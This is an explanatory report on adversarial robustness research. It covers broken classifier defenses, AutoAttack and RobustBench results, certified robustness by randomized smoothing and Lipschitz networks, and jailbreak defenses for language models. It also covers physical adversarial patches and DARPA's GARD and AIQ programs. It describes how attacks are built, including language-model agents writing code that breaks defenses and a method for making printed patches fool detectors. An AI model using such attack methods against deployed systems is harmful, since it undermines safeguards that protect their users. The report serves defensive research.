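Some failures came from small mistakes. One defense tried to detect altered images, and its designers tested it with their own version of PGD, which left out the sign function in the formula above. When the model was very confident, the gradient was tiny, so the attack hardly changed the image. The researchers built a better attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 without the detector flagging any images.

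Another defense was simple and carefully tested, and the researchers initially expected it to withstand their attacks. Its designers' attack maximized a quantity that could rise without changing the model's answer, which wasted part of the attack's budget. Using a better objective, the researchers lowered the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, again below that of ordinary adversarial training.

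Defense agencies helped pay for this paper. Its acknowledgments list a DARPA contract, an IARPA contract, a gift from the Open Philanthropy Project, and funding from Google, the NSF, and Swiss and German public sources. The list doesn't include GARD or TrojAI.

### A common test

These failures made it hard to compare defenses, since a high score could come from a strong model or a badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein addressed this in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD. Another looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and the last, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients.

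AutoAttack does not require the user to tune any settings, which removes one way to run a weak test by accident. It counts the model as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. If one attack fools the model on images 1 and 2, and another on images 2 and 3, the model has failed on all three. Averaging the results of the attacks would undercount these failures.

*RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, then introduced a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack. The paper's acknowledgments list US Army and Navy research offices, NSF and German public funders, among others, but not DARPA.

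To avoid another round of false successes, the RobustBench leaderboard excludes defenses that use randomness or run an optimization while classifying an image. Such features often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. Anyone can compare the remaining models fairly, but the leaderboard leaves out many of the defenses people have tried.

AutoAttack also has limits. It cannot be applied directly to many defenses that detect and reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues reported that it had been used on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and that in two of those cases it only partially succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defense completely. RobustBench therefore lists the AutoAttack score beside the best known robust accuracy, which can be lower if someone has found a better attack.

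### The record since 2017

This table gives some of the main results on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. A dash means the source lists only accuracy under attack.

| Year | Training data beyond CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | Unlabeled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Generated images | – | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Generated images | – | 71.1% |
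| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2017 figure is from Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD. The later scores were measured with AutoAttack, which is usually somewhat harder to withstand, so the real improvement is probably a little larger than 28 points. The 2019 result appears in a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, and the 2021 result in CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which set the 2024 record, is the source of the last two figures.

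Accuracy on unaltered images rose along with accuracy under attack, mainly because researchers trained the models on more images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. The 2024 leader also trained on 300 million pictures from an image generator, or 6,000 for every real one. Another model in the same study trained only on generated pictures and classified 71.7% of images correctly under attack.

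Larger networks also helped, but more data could partly replace size. Bartoldson and colleagues had set out to beat an earlier record holder. A network less than a third its size, trained with the same amount of compute, scored about a point higher because it trained on more images.

The US Department of Energy paid for the 2024 record through Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's internal research program. The leaderboard entries don't list funders, so other sources are needed to determine who paid for the improvements between 2019 and 2023.

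Which model now leads depends on the score used. RobustBench lists a 2024 model that scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, above the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' model. The higher-scoring model is theirs with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. When the attack used a smooth stand-in for the add-on, much as in the attack on thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the original model first.

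The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench lists a score of 44.78% for a model with MeanSparse, but that fell to 42.25% under the better attack, which took MeanSparse into account. This is slightly below the 42.66% that the same model scores without MeanSparse.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the old score, 75.28% accuracy, for the CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse, which it calls the most robust. The newest CIFAR-10 models in that July 2026 comparison were from 2024. This might mean progress has slowed, or just that researchers have moved on to other problems and stopped submitting.

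ImageNet scores have risen too, from a lower start. Two of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 were claimed to work on ImageNet, and both fell to 0% accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for selected later models on 1,000 images. A 2020 model classified 40.0% correctly under AutoAttack and 70.5% without an attack. A 2022 model reached 49.6% and 75.8%, and a 2023 model reached 53.6% and 75.0%.

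The highest ImageNet accuracy under attack in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%, and the same model scores 78.80% on unaltered images. That model also uses MeanSparse, so its accuracy under attack is somewhat doubtful until someone tests it with the better attack. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet attacker can change each pixel value by only half as much.

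### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models still make more mistakes than ordinary classifiers when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Bunzel also found that papers rarely report this difference.

The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, while the leading robust model classifies 93.7% correctly, making more than twelve times as many errors. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and the robust one fails on 26% of them, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. A photo-sorting app will never receive that many attacked images. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious,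 but in a military system, a single error at the wrong moment could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones, so the robust model might be worth using even if attacks are rare.

### How far more computing could go

If more data and larger networks drove the gains, a natural response is to keep adding both. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this would go by training many networks, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfectly realistic generated images, it is

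L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, and the loss approaches E but cannot fall below it. The researchers used higher values of E and B for less realistic images.

The fitted floor corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack, but approaching it would take an impractical amount of computation. The record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and the researchers estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰, or up to a billion times as many. Even for pictures only 32 pixels wide, that would occupy 25,000 top-end AI chips for roughly 3,000 years. Large further gains therefore require better methods, not just more computation.

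The comparison with people came from a small experiment. After AutoAttack altered the 10,000 test images, the record model misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team tried to classify those 2,629 images, and so did GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret pictures. Assuming the people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the fitted ceiling.

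People failed on some images because the attack had changed what the picture showed. A photograph labeled "horse" might no longer look like a horse to anyone. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice because the attack had made the image look like another class. A model that gives the original label for such an image is arguably wrong, even though its answer counts as correct.

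Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which leaves the gap almost unchanged at about 17 points. The flawed images explain why 100% is out of reach on this test, but not why the model does worse than people.

Both estimates have weaknesses. The ceiling comes from extending a curve far beyond any trained model. That curve is based on one family of networks and one style of training, and a better method could change the ceiling. The human test had only three participants, all from the team, and used attacks designed to fool the model. Attacks designed to fool people might lower the human score too.

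### Attacks outside the budget

The invalid images show that the 8/255 limit is sometimes too generous. In other ways it is too narrow, because it restricts only the largest change to any single pixel value. Another common rule limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard for this rule, with a limit of 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

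An attack that stays within one limit can exceed the other. Under the total limit, an attacker can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times the per-number limit of 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a total change of about 1.7, more than three times the total limit. Training a model against one type of attack may therefore not expose it to anything like the other.

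DARPA named this drawback in its call for GARD. Athalye and colleagues had already warned of it in 2018, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review of the field, reached a similar conclusion about adversarial training with PGD.

An attacker who doesn't mind a visibly odd image can also exceed the limit a network was trained to withstand, and exceeding it slightly can be enough to fool the network. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It got 89% right under their strongest attack within that limit, but accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

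A developer can train a classifier on more kinds of image change, but has to think of them first, and the extra training takes more computation. The leaderboards track progress on the kinds of change researchers have agreed to measure. They don't give an overall probability that an attack will succeed, because that depends on what the attacker tries.

### Attacks written by language models

Finding the weakness in an unusual defense used to take an expert. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated," because each has to fit a particular defense. Language models have since begun to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they could do by giving them the code for real defenses and asking them to write programs that break those defenses.

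The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for image defenses with public code that still ran, and found 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simpler defenses from Google's self-study course, which DARPA had released with GARD's tools. An attack succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images while keeping its changes within a set limit.

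The AI agent, a language model that could run code and read the results, had to get each defense running, make its gradient usable, try a one-step attack, and then extend that attack to PGD. The best agent on the real defenses used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 real defenses, it got 31 running, made the gradient usable for 22, completed the one-step attack on 13 and completed PGD on 11, a success rate of about 21%. An agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the classroom defenses but only about 13% of the real ones.

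Messy code caused much of the difficulty. The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version did not have. When a defense obfuscated its gradients, the agents could sometimes run PGD but never worked out why the attack was failing.

Some defenses survived because their software was old, so the survivors are not necessarily strong. The pass mark, half of a network's ordinary accuracy, also favors adversarial training. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues would count as unbroken because its accuracy under attack, 45.8%, is above its pass mark of 43.7%. Conversely, the researchers cautioned that some of their implementations were simplified, so a successful attack does not prove that the original defense is broken.

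AI agents' scores on *AutoAdvExBench* rose quickly. In the paper's later conference version, an agent with Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. Much more capable models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. By March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) had reported that AI agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing attack methods.

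In the original tests by Carlini and colleagues, attacking one defense cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the language model.

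## Did mathematical guarantees of robustness get stronger?

Guarantees became much stronger after 2019, but they still cover only very small changes to an image. Under one standard limit on the size of those changes, the share of ImageNet photographs that a classifier provably gets right rose from 49% in 2019 to 71% in 2022, and a small test in 2025 found 74%. Under the looser limit that ImageNet attack tests use, the same classifiers have no guaranteed answers.

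A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated budget, will alter the model's answer. The answer may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy therefore counts only answers that are both certified and correct. Someone using the system on new images has no correct labels to compare with, so they learn only that the answer is stable. A certificate also gives no protection against an attacker who exceeds the budget.

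Most certificates for images limit the total change, measured as L2 distance, rather than the change to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. With a limit of 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, each could change by only about a third of 1/255.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

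The leading method is randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a more robust one by having it vote on many noisy copies of the input. Earlier researchers had introduced the method but could prove only part of the protection it gives. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact guarantee. Their procedure works like this:

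1. Make 100,000 copies of the image and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in each copy. The spread of the noise is σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies. The most common answer becomes the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the vote count, calculate a lower bound pA on the true probability of the winning answer and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other answer. These bounds allow for luck in the draw.
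4. Convert the two probabilities into a radius R, the L2 budget within which the answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies come out as "stop sign." With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that answer is at least 98.9%, which leaves at most 1.1% for any other answer. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29 and Φ⁻¹(0.011) is −2.29, so

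R = 0.125 × (2.29 + 2.29) = 0.57.

This image counts as certified at a radius of 0.5 but not at 1.0.

The method works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those that fit the vote count, would suffer most from a given shift. For that worst case, a shift of size s lowers the winning probability to

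Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ),

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a position back into a probability. In the stop sign example, a shift of 0.25 lowers it from 98.9% to 90%, and a shift of 0.57 lowers it to 50%, at which point another answer could win. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

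The guarantee is statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance that the calculated radius is too large. A system in use also falls short of the theory because it cannot make 100,000 copies of every image. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues got an answer for an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the classifier abstain often with a change just inside the radius that brings the vote near a tie.

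A grant from the research center of Bosch, the German engineering company, supported Cohen. The paper credits no defense agency.

### Proofs without random noise

Other methods examine the network itself and give guarantees that don't depend on chance. One of these, bound propagation, follows the range of possible values through the network. If a pixel's red value can be anything from 112 to 128, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each unit in the first layer. It then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the second layer, and so on. The answer is safe if the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

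These ranges are often far too wide. Suppose one unit calculates a − b and another calculates b − a, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Each result lies between −1 and 1, so simple bound propagation gives their sum a range of −2 to 2, although the sum is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this limits what it can learn. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no such method that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

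Some of the published progress was also overstated. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) examined training with interval bound propagation, the simple version described above, and found that choosing a method's settings on the test images almost always gave better results than choosing them on separate images. It concluded that earlier results, including those for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, were substantially inflated.

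A different approach limits how fast a network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Take a network that chooses between two classes by whether its output f(x) is above or below zero. Its answer cannot change within a radius of

|f(x)| / K.

If the output is 0.7 and K is 1, the radius is 0.7. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe value for K. But if each of 20 layers could double a change, the product would be about a million and the radius would be 0.0000007. Few changes would double at every layer, so this bound is usually much too pessimistic. Designers avoid the problem by building networks from layers that preserve distances, which keeps the product at 1.

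For years this worked only for fairly small networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled it to 2 billion weights, whereas the earlier networks in their ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million. They found a way to use less computation to keep the layers distance-preserving during training. They also proved that a filter working on one channel at a time preserves distances only if all it does is shift the signal and possibly flip its sign, and then replaced the usual image filters with operations that shift parts of the network's internal signals sideways.

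Randomized smoothing rests on the same principle. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that adding noise ensures that Φ⁻¹ of an answer's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image. In the stop sign example, this value starts at 2.29 and can fall by at most 4 per unit, so the image must change by at least 0.57, the same radius as before, for it to reach zero. Smoothing requires many runs of the classifier, whereas a Lipschitz network needs only one because its slow rate of change is built in.

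### The record from 2019 to 2026

The largest single gain in certified accuracy on ImageNet came from using an image generator. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, so it is also good at cleaning up noisy photographs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a publicly available diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier, with no further training of either on ImageNet. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from the previous best of 57% to 71.1%.

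The researchers removed the noise in a single step because the usual many-step process tends to add invented details, which make a picture look more realistic but can change what it shows. Training on a wide range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier labeled 72.3% correctly after a standard diffusion model cleaned them, compared with 60.1% after cleaning by a model trained only on that noise level. The researchers worked at Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, and the paper names no funder.

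Later work improved how cleaning and classification fit together. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to do both. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model but searched for noise that it would misestimate in the most damaging way, then trained the classifier on the resulting errors, much as adversarial training searches for damaging changes to an image.

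This table gives certified accuracy at fixed L2 radii. A row can combine several models, because researchers choose the best noise level or training setup for each radius. A dash means the source gives no figure for that radius.

| Year | Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Original smoothing | 49% | 37% | 19% | 43% | 22% |
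| 2022 | Diffusion model added | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| 2025 | One network for cleaning and classifying | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 61.4% | 39.2% |
| 2025 | Classifier trained on the worst cleaning mistakes | 74% | 64% | 40% | 62.8% | 46.6% |
| 2026 | Lipschitz network | – | 22.4% | – | – | – |

The highest ImageNet scores were measured on only 100 photographs, so the 74% at a radius of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 9 points and may be no better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000. The improvement at larger radii is more convincing. At a radius of 1.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56%, compared with 38.1% in 2022.

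Lei and colleagues reported beating the 2022 method at every radius, although the table shows their model scoring lower on ImageNet at radii 0.5 and 1.0. They compared their model with their own run of the 2022 method, which used a weaker classifier and reached only 61.0% at radius 0.5. Some of the original 2022 result therefore came from an especially good classifier rather than from the defense. A US Navy research grant supported one of the paper's eight authors.

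On CIFAR-10, most of the progress at a radius of 0.5 came almost immediately. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, a 2019 method that trained the smoothed classifier on attacked images and used extra data had already reached 63.4% certified accuracy, two points below the highest figure in the table. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy has kept rising and is now about twice that of the original 2019 work.

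Lipschitz networks have also improved but remain behind smoothing. Their designers usually report results at a smaller radius, 36/255, or about 0.14. At that radius, the best CIFAR-10 score in the comparison by Hu and colleagues is 81.7%, up from about 63% for the best 2021 network, though the newer network was also trained on generated images. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, Hu and colleagues' network raised the best Lipschitz result from 14.2% to 22.4%, still well below what smoothing can certify.

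### The price of a guarantee

Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, so 1,000 photographs would have taken more than a day on their hardware. Many papers therefore report results on a few hundred. Diffusion models increased the computation further. Lei and colleagues measured almost 4 minutes per photograph for the 2022 method with 10,000 noisy copies, and 52 minutes for a version that cleaned each copy in several steps and took repeated votes. Their own network took 6 seconds per photograph.

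*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cut the time randomized smoothing takes by nearly a factor of ten by calculating how noise passes through a simplified version of the network. Lipschitz networks are faster still. In tests of labeling every pixel in an image, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to beat a Lipschitz certificate for the same network. At equal robustness, the Lipschitz certificate was more than 2,000 times faster.

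Using more copies also does little to increase the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius provable with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. A million copies would raise that limit to about 4.3σ.

A much larger radius therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the picture. In the original work, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0. Diffusion models made this trade-off less severe. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate without smoothing, and 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% accurate with smoothing at the same three noise levels. A guarantee at a radius of 2.0 still means more than three times as many errors on ordinary photographs as the classifier makes without smoothing.

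### The dimension barrier

The main empirical leaderboards limit the change to each color value in an image separately, which researchers call an L∞ budget. An L2 certificate covers this budget only if its radius reaches the farthest allowed image. If an image has d color values and each can change by ε, the farthest allowed image is ε√d away. That distance is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 6.1 for ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

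These distances let us compare certified and empirical accuracy under the same budget. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table at a radius of 1.0 is 46.6%. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so at 1.74 it is at least 27 points below the 73.7% that the record model gets right under attack. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers in the table used noise of at most σ = 1.0, which limits their certified radius to about 3.8. Their certified accuracy at 6.1 is therefore zero, while a 2023 model trained to resist attacks gets 53.6% right under AutoAttack.

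Part of this gap comes from the proofs. A radius large enough to cover every image in the L∞ budget also covers many images outside it, so a classifier may resist every attack within the budget and still not qualify for a certificate. Cohen and colleagues suspected that another kind of noise might give better guarantees for other budgets.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the most natural alternatives would not help much. Their result covers budgets that measure change with an Lp distance,

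(|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

where δ₁ to δ_d are the changes to the d numbers. L2 is the case p = 2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can prove shrinks at least as fast as

σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

With p = 2, the exponent is zero, so the number of dimensions, d, has no effect. With L∞, the radius shrinks as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other kinds of noise can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

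The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the numbers in the image and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum, while an attacker's changes add up. With σ = 0.25, noise typically moves the total for an ImageNet picture by 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97, but raising every number by 1/255 moves it by 590. Noise with a different distribution makes little difference, because the sum of many independent random values follows a bell curve almost regardless of how each value is distributed.

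A real image classifier may be much less fragile than this calculation implies. But smoothing treats the classifier as a black box and uses only how often each answer appears, so its guarantee has to hold for the worst classifier that would give the same counts. The theorem therefore does not rule out better guarantees from methods that use more information about the classifier or fit the noise to each image. It also assumes that the noise in each number is independent and follows the same distribution, though Kumar and colleagues found similar or worse limits for one kind of noise that is not independent.

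Cohen and colleagues had suggested that high-resolution images should remain recognizable under more noise, because neighboring pixels repeat much of the same information. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the L∞ radius would not shrink. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions and found that it held to some extent, with larger images getting larger certificates. But people usually use high-resolution images for tasks that need fine detail. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same noise level, the L2 radius did not grow substantially, so the L∞ radius shrank almost as fast as the formula suggests.

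*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) responded by adding the noise in lower-dimensional spaces and proving a robustness radius for the full image. Its guarantees are still for L2 budgets.

The work by Kumar and colleagues is one of the clearest theoretical results that GARD supported. Its acknowledgements list the number of DARPA's GARD solicitation, HR001119S0026, along with another award number, the National Science Foundation and a Simons fellowship. DARPA had asked for theory about the situations in which a defender can hope to succeed, and this work identifies a common situation in which the leading method cannot guarantee much.

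### Certificates for language models

An attacker can change an image's pixel values slightly, but text has no equivalent values. Certificates for language models therefore cover only attacks that change a limited number of characters or words, or they rely on an assumption about how the attack works.

SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This can work because some jailbreaks depend on a precise string of characters and fail if a few of them change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the defense's guarantee in full. The proof assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters in its string have changed, and uses this to calculate the chance that a randomly altered copy defeats the attack. If that chance is 80%, a majority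 of 11 copies will defeat the attack 98.8% of the time.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two well-known jailbreaks and found that their success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. It replaced the strict assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with at least a certain probability after k changes. The new assumption is more realistic, but the probability comes from measurements of existing attacks, so the guarantee would not apply to a jailbreak designed to survive character changes. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images needs no such assumption, because it covers every change up to a given size.

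Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, came closer to that kind of guarantee. Their method keeps the fixed parts of a prompt, randomly deletes pieces of the rest, and takes a vote over many such samples. For example, if an attacker changes 3 of the 100 words they can alter, and each sample keeps 10 of those 100, about 73% of the samples will contain none of the changed words. The attacker can influence only the other 27%, so a model that would have refused 78% of the samples without the attack will still refuse more than half.

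A model that sees only a tenth of a request may not understand it, so the researchers also trained the model to work with incomplete text. On Llama-3, an open-weight language model, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defenses that alter characters. These results are empirical, and the certificate covers only attacks that change a limited number of pieces. An attacker who rewrites the entire request can easily exceed that limit.

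Other work has applied certificates to narrower uses of language models. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) added noise to measurements of network traffic before a language model judged whether the traffic was an attack. The detector scored up to 30 percentage points higher against tested attacks than its certificates guaranteed, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the empirical one leaves out cases that the detector got wrong without an attack. The certificates cover only limited changes to the traffic measurements, so they do not apply to jailbreaks.

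### AI Quantified

DARPA has since begun looking for a different kind of guarantee. In May 2024, it announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a program that tests whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do (DARPA, 2024). AIQ is about generalization, or whether good results on one set of questions will carry over to other questions and to real use, whereas an image certificate covers small changes to one known picture.

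DARPA complained that developers test AI systems with quizzes like those given to people. A chatbot that passes may give a different answer if someone slightly rewords the question or reorders its words, so the score guarantees little. In its call for proposals, DARPA wrote that methods for guaranteeing an AI system's capabilities and limitations "do not currently exist."

The program splits the work between theory and testing, much as GARD did. One group of teams develops the mathematical foundations, and another checks the results on AI models at scale, according to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the company won a $3.7 million contract to build the evaluation software and run tests.

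Patrick Shafto, AIQ's program manager, reviewed the program's first year in a keynote talk at a machine learning conference. In the abstract of *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment." Shafto saw promising ways to combine theory with benchmarks, but the abstract does not name any guarantee that the program had already achieved.

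## Did defenses work against physical objects, sound and video?

GARD-funded defenses did well against stickers and some audio attacks when researchers added the attack to a stored file. Much less evidence comes from tests with real objects in front of cameras. One GARD-funded defense cut the success rate of photographed patches by almost three-quarters, but only from 11 successful photographs to 3.

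A military user has good reason to worry more about a sticker or a camouflage pattern than about faint pixel noise, because adding noise usually requires breaking into the network that carries the image. An intruder with that access could also launch more destructive attacks, as Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues pointed out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Their study, which the RAND research institute finished in August 2021 for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, therefore assumed that an enemy would have to alter physical objects or transmitted signals.

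### How a patch survives outside the computer

To design a pattern that still works after printing, from different distances and angles, attackers use Expectation over Transformation, a method that searches for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views:

minimize over p the average of L(f(t(x, p)), y′).

Here p is the patch, x a background photograph, t a random way of placing the patch in it, f the model under attack, and y′ the wrong answer the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the model gives that answer. In each round, the software pastes the patch into scenes at random positions, sizes and rotations, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. The attacker can simulate dimmer or brighter light in the same way. Patterns that still work after these changes tend to be bold and colorful, so people notice them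 and software can be trained to detect them.

### How often printed patches worked

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested such patches in ordinary public places. The researchers, from the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, attacked three object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They designed each patch to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as a person or a suitcase. They made a round patch and a square patch for each detector and each of ten target objects, 60 in all.

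In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers used their phones to photograph the patches, which were printed on matte cardstock and measured ten inches across. They took the photographs indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. The resulting dataset has 1,011 photographs, and the patch usually fills about 2% of the picture.

This table shows how often each detector reported the attacker's chosen object when the patch was designed for that detector. "Small" patches fill less than 10% of the picture.

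| Detector | Pasted in digitally | Photographed | Small, pasted in | Small, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

A patch's size in the picture seems to have mattered more than whether it was printed and photographed. In the first two columns, the photographed patches worked much less often than the digital ones, but the digital ones were also much larger, filling 5% to 25% of the picture. Among small patches the difference mostly disappears, and for Faster R-CNN the photographed ones did better. The attack worked in about half of the photographs where the patch filled 10% or more of the picture, compared with about 6% of the rest, although only 64 photographs had a patch that large.

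The attack also worked less often at steeper angles. Against Faster R-CNN, it succeeded in 21% of the photographs taken nearly head-on, 16% of the angled ones and none of the nine taken at a severe angle. The researchers had not simulated tilt when they designed the patches. The success rate ranged from 0% to 14% on detectors that they had not designed the patches for.

The detectors reported some kind of false object much more often, in 20% to 43% of photographs when the patch matched the detector. Some of these errors may have had little to do with the optimized pattern. The detectors often labeled round patches as doughnuts or frisbees and square ones as books or televisions, and plain colorful cardboard might cause the same mistakes.

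A model that Braunegg and colleagues trained on digitally pasted patches located 98% of the photographed patches. Another model, trained on patches of random noise, did just as well, so bright colors and simple shapes were probably enough to identify the patches. An attacker who knew about such a model could try a duller pattern.

Although DARPA released APRICOT with GARD's tools, the paper's acknowledgments name no funder.

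### Finding the patch and blacking it out

If software can find a patch, it can also remove it. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, built a defense on this idea with GARD funding. It works in three steps:

1. A small network marks every pixel that looks like part of a patch.
2. The software compares the marked area with every possible square of several sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels on a side, and keeps the squares that nearly match.
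3. It blacks out all of those squares and passes the picture to an ordinary object detector.

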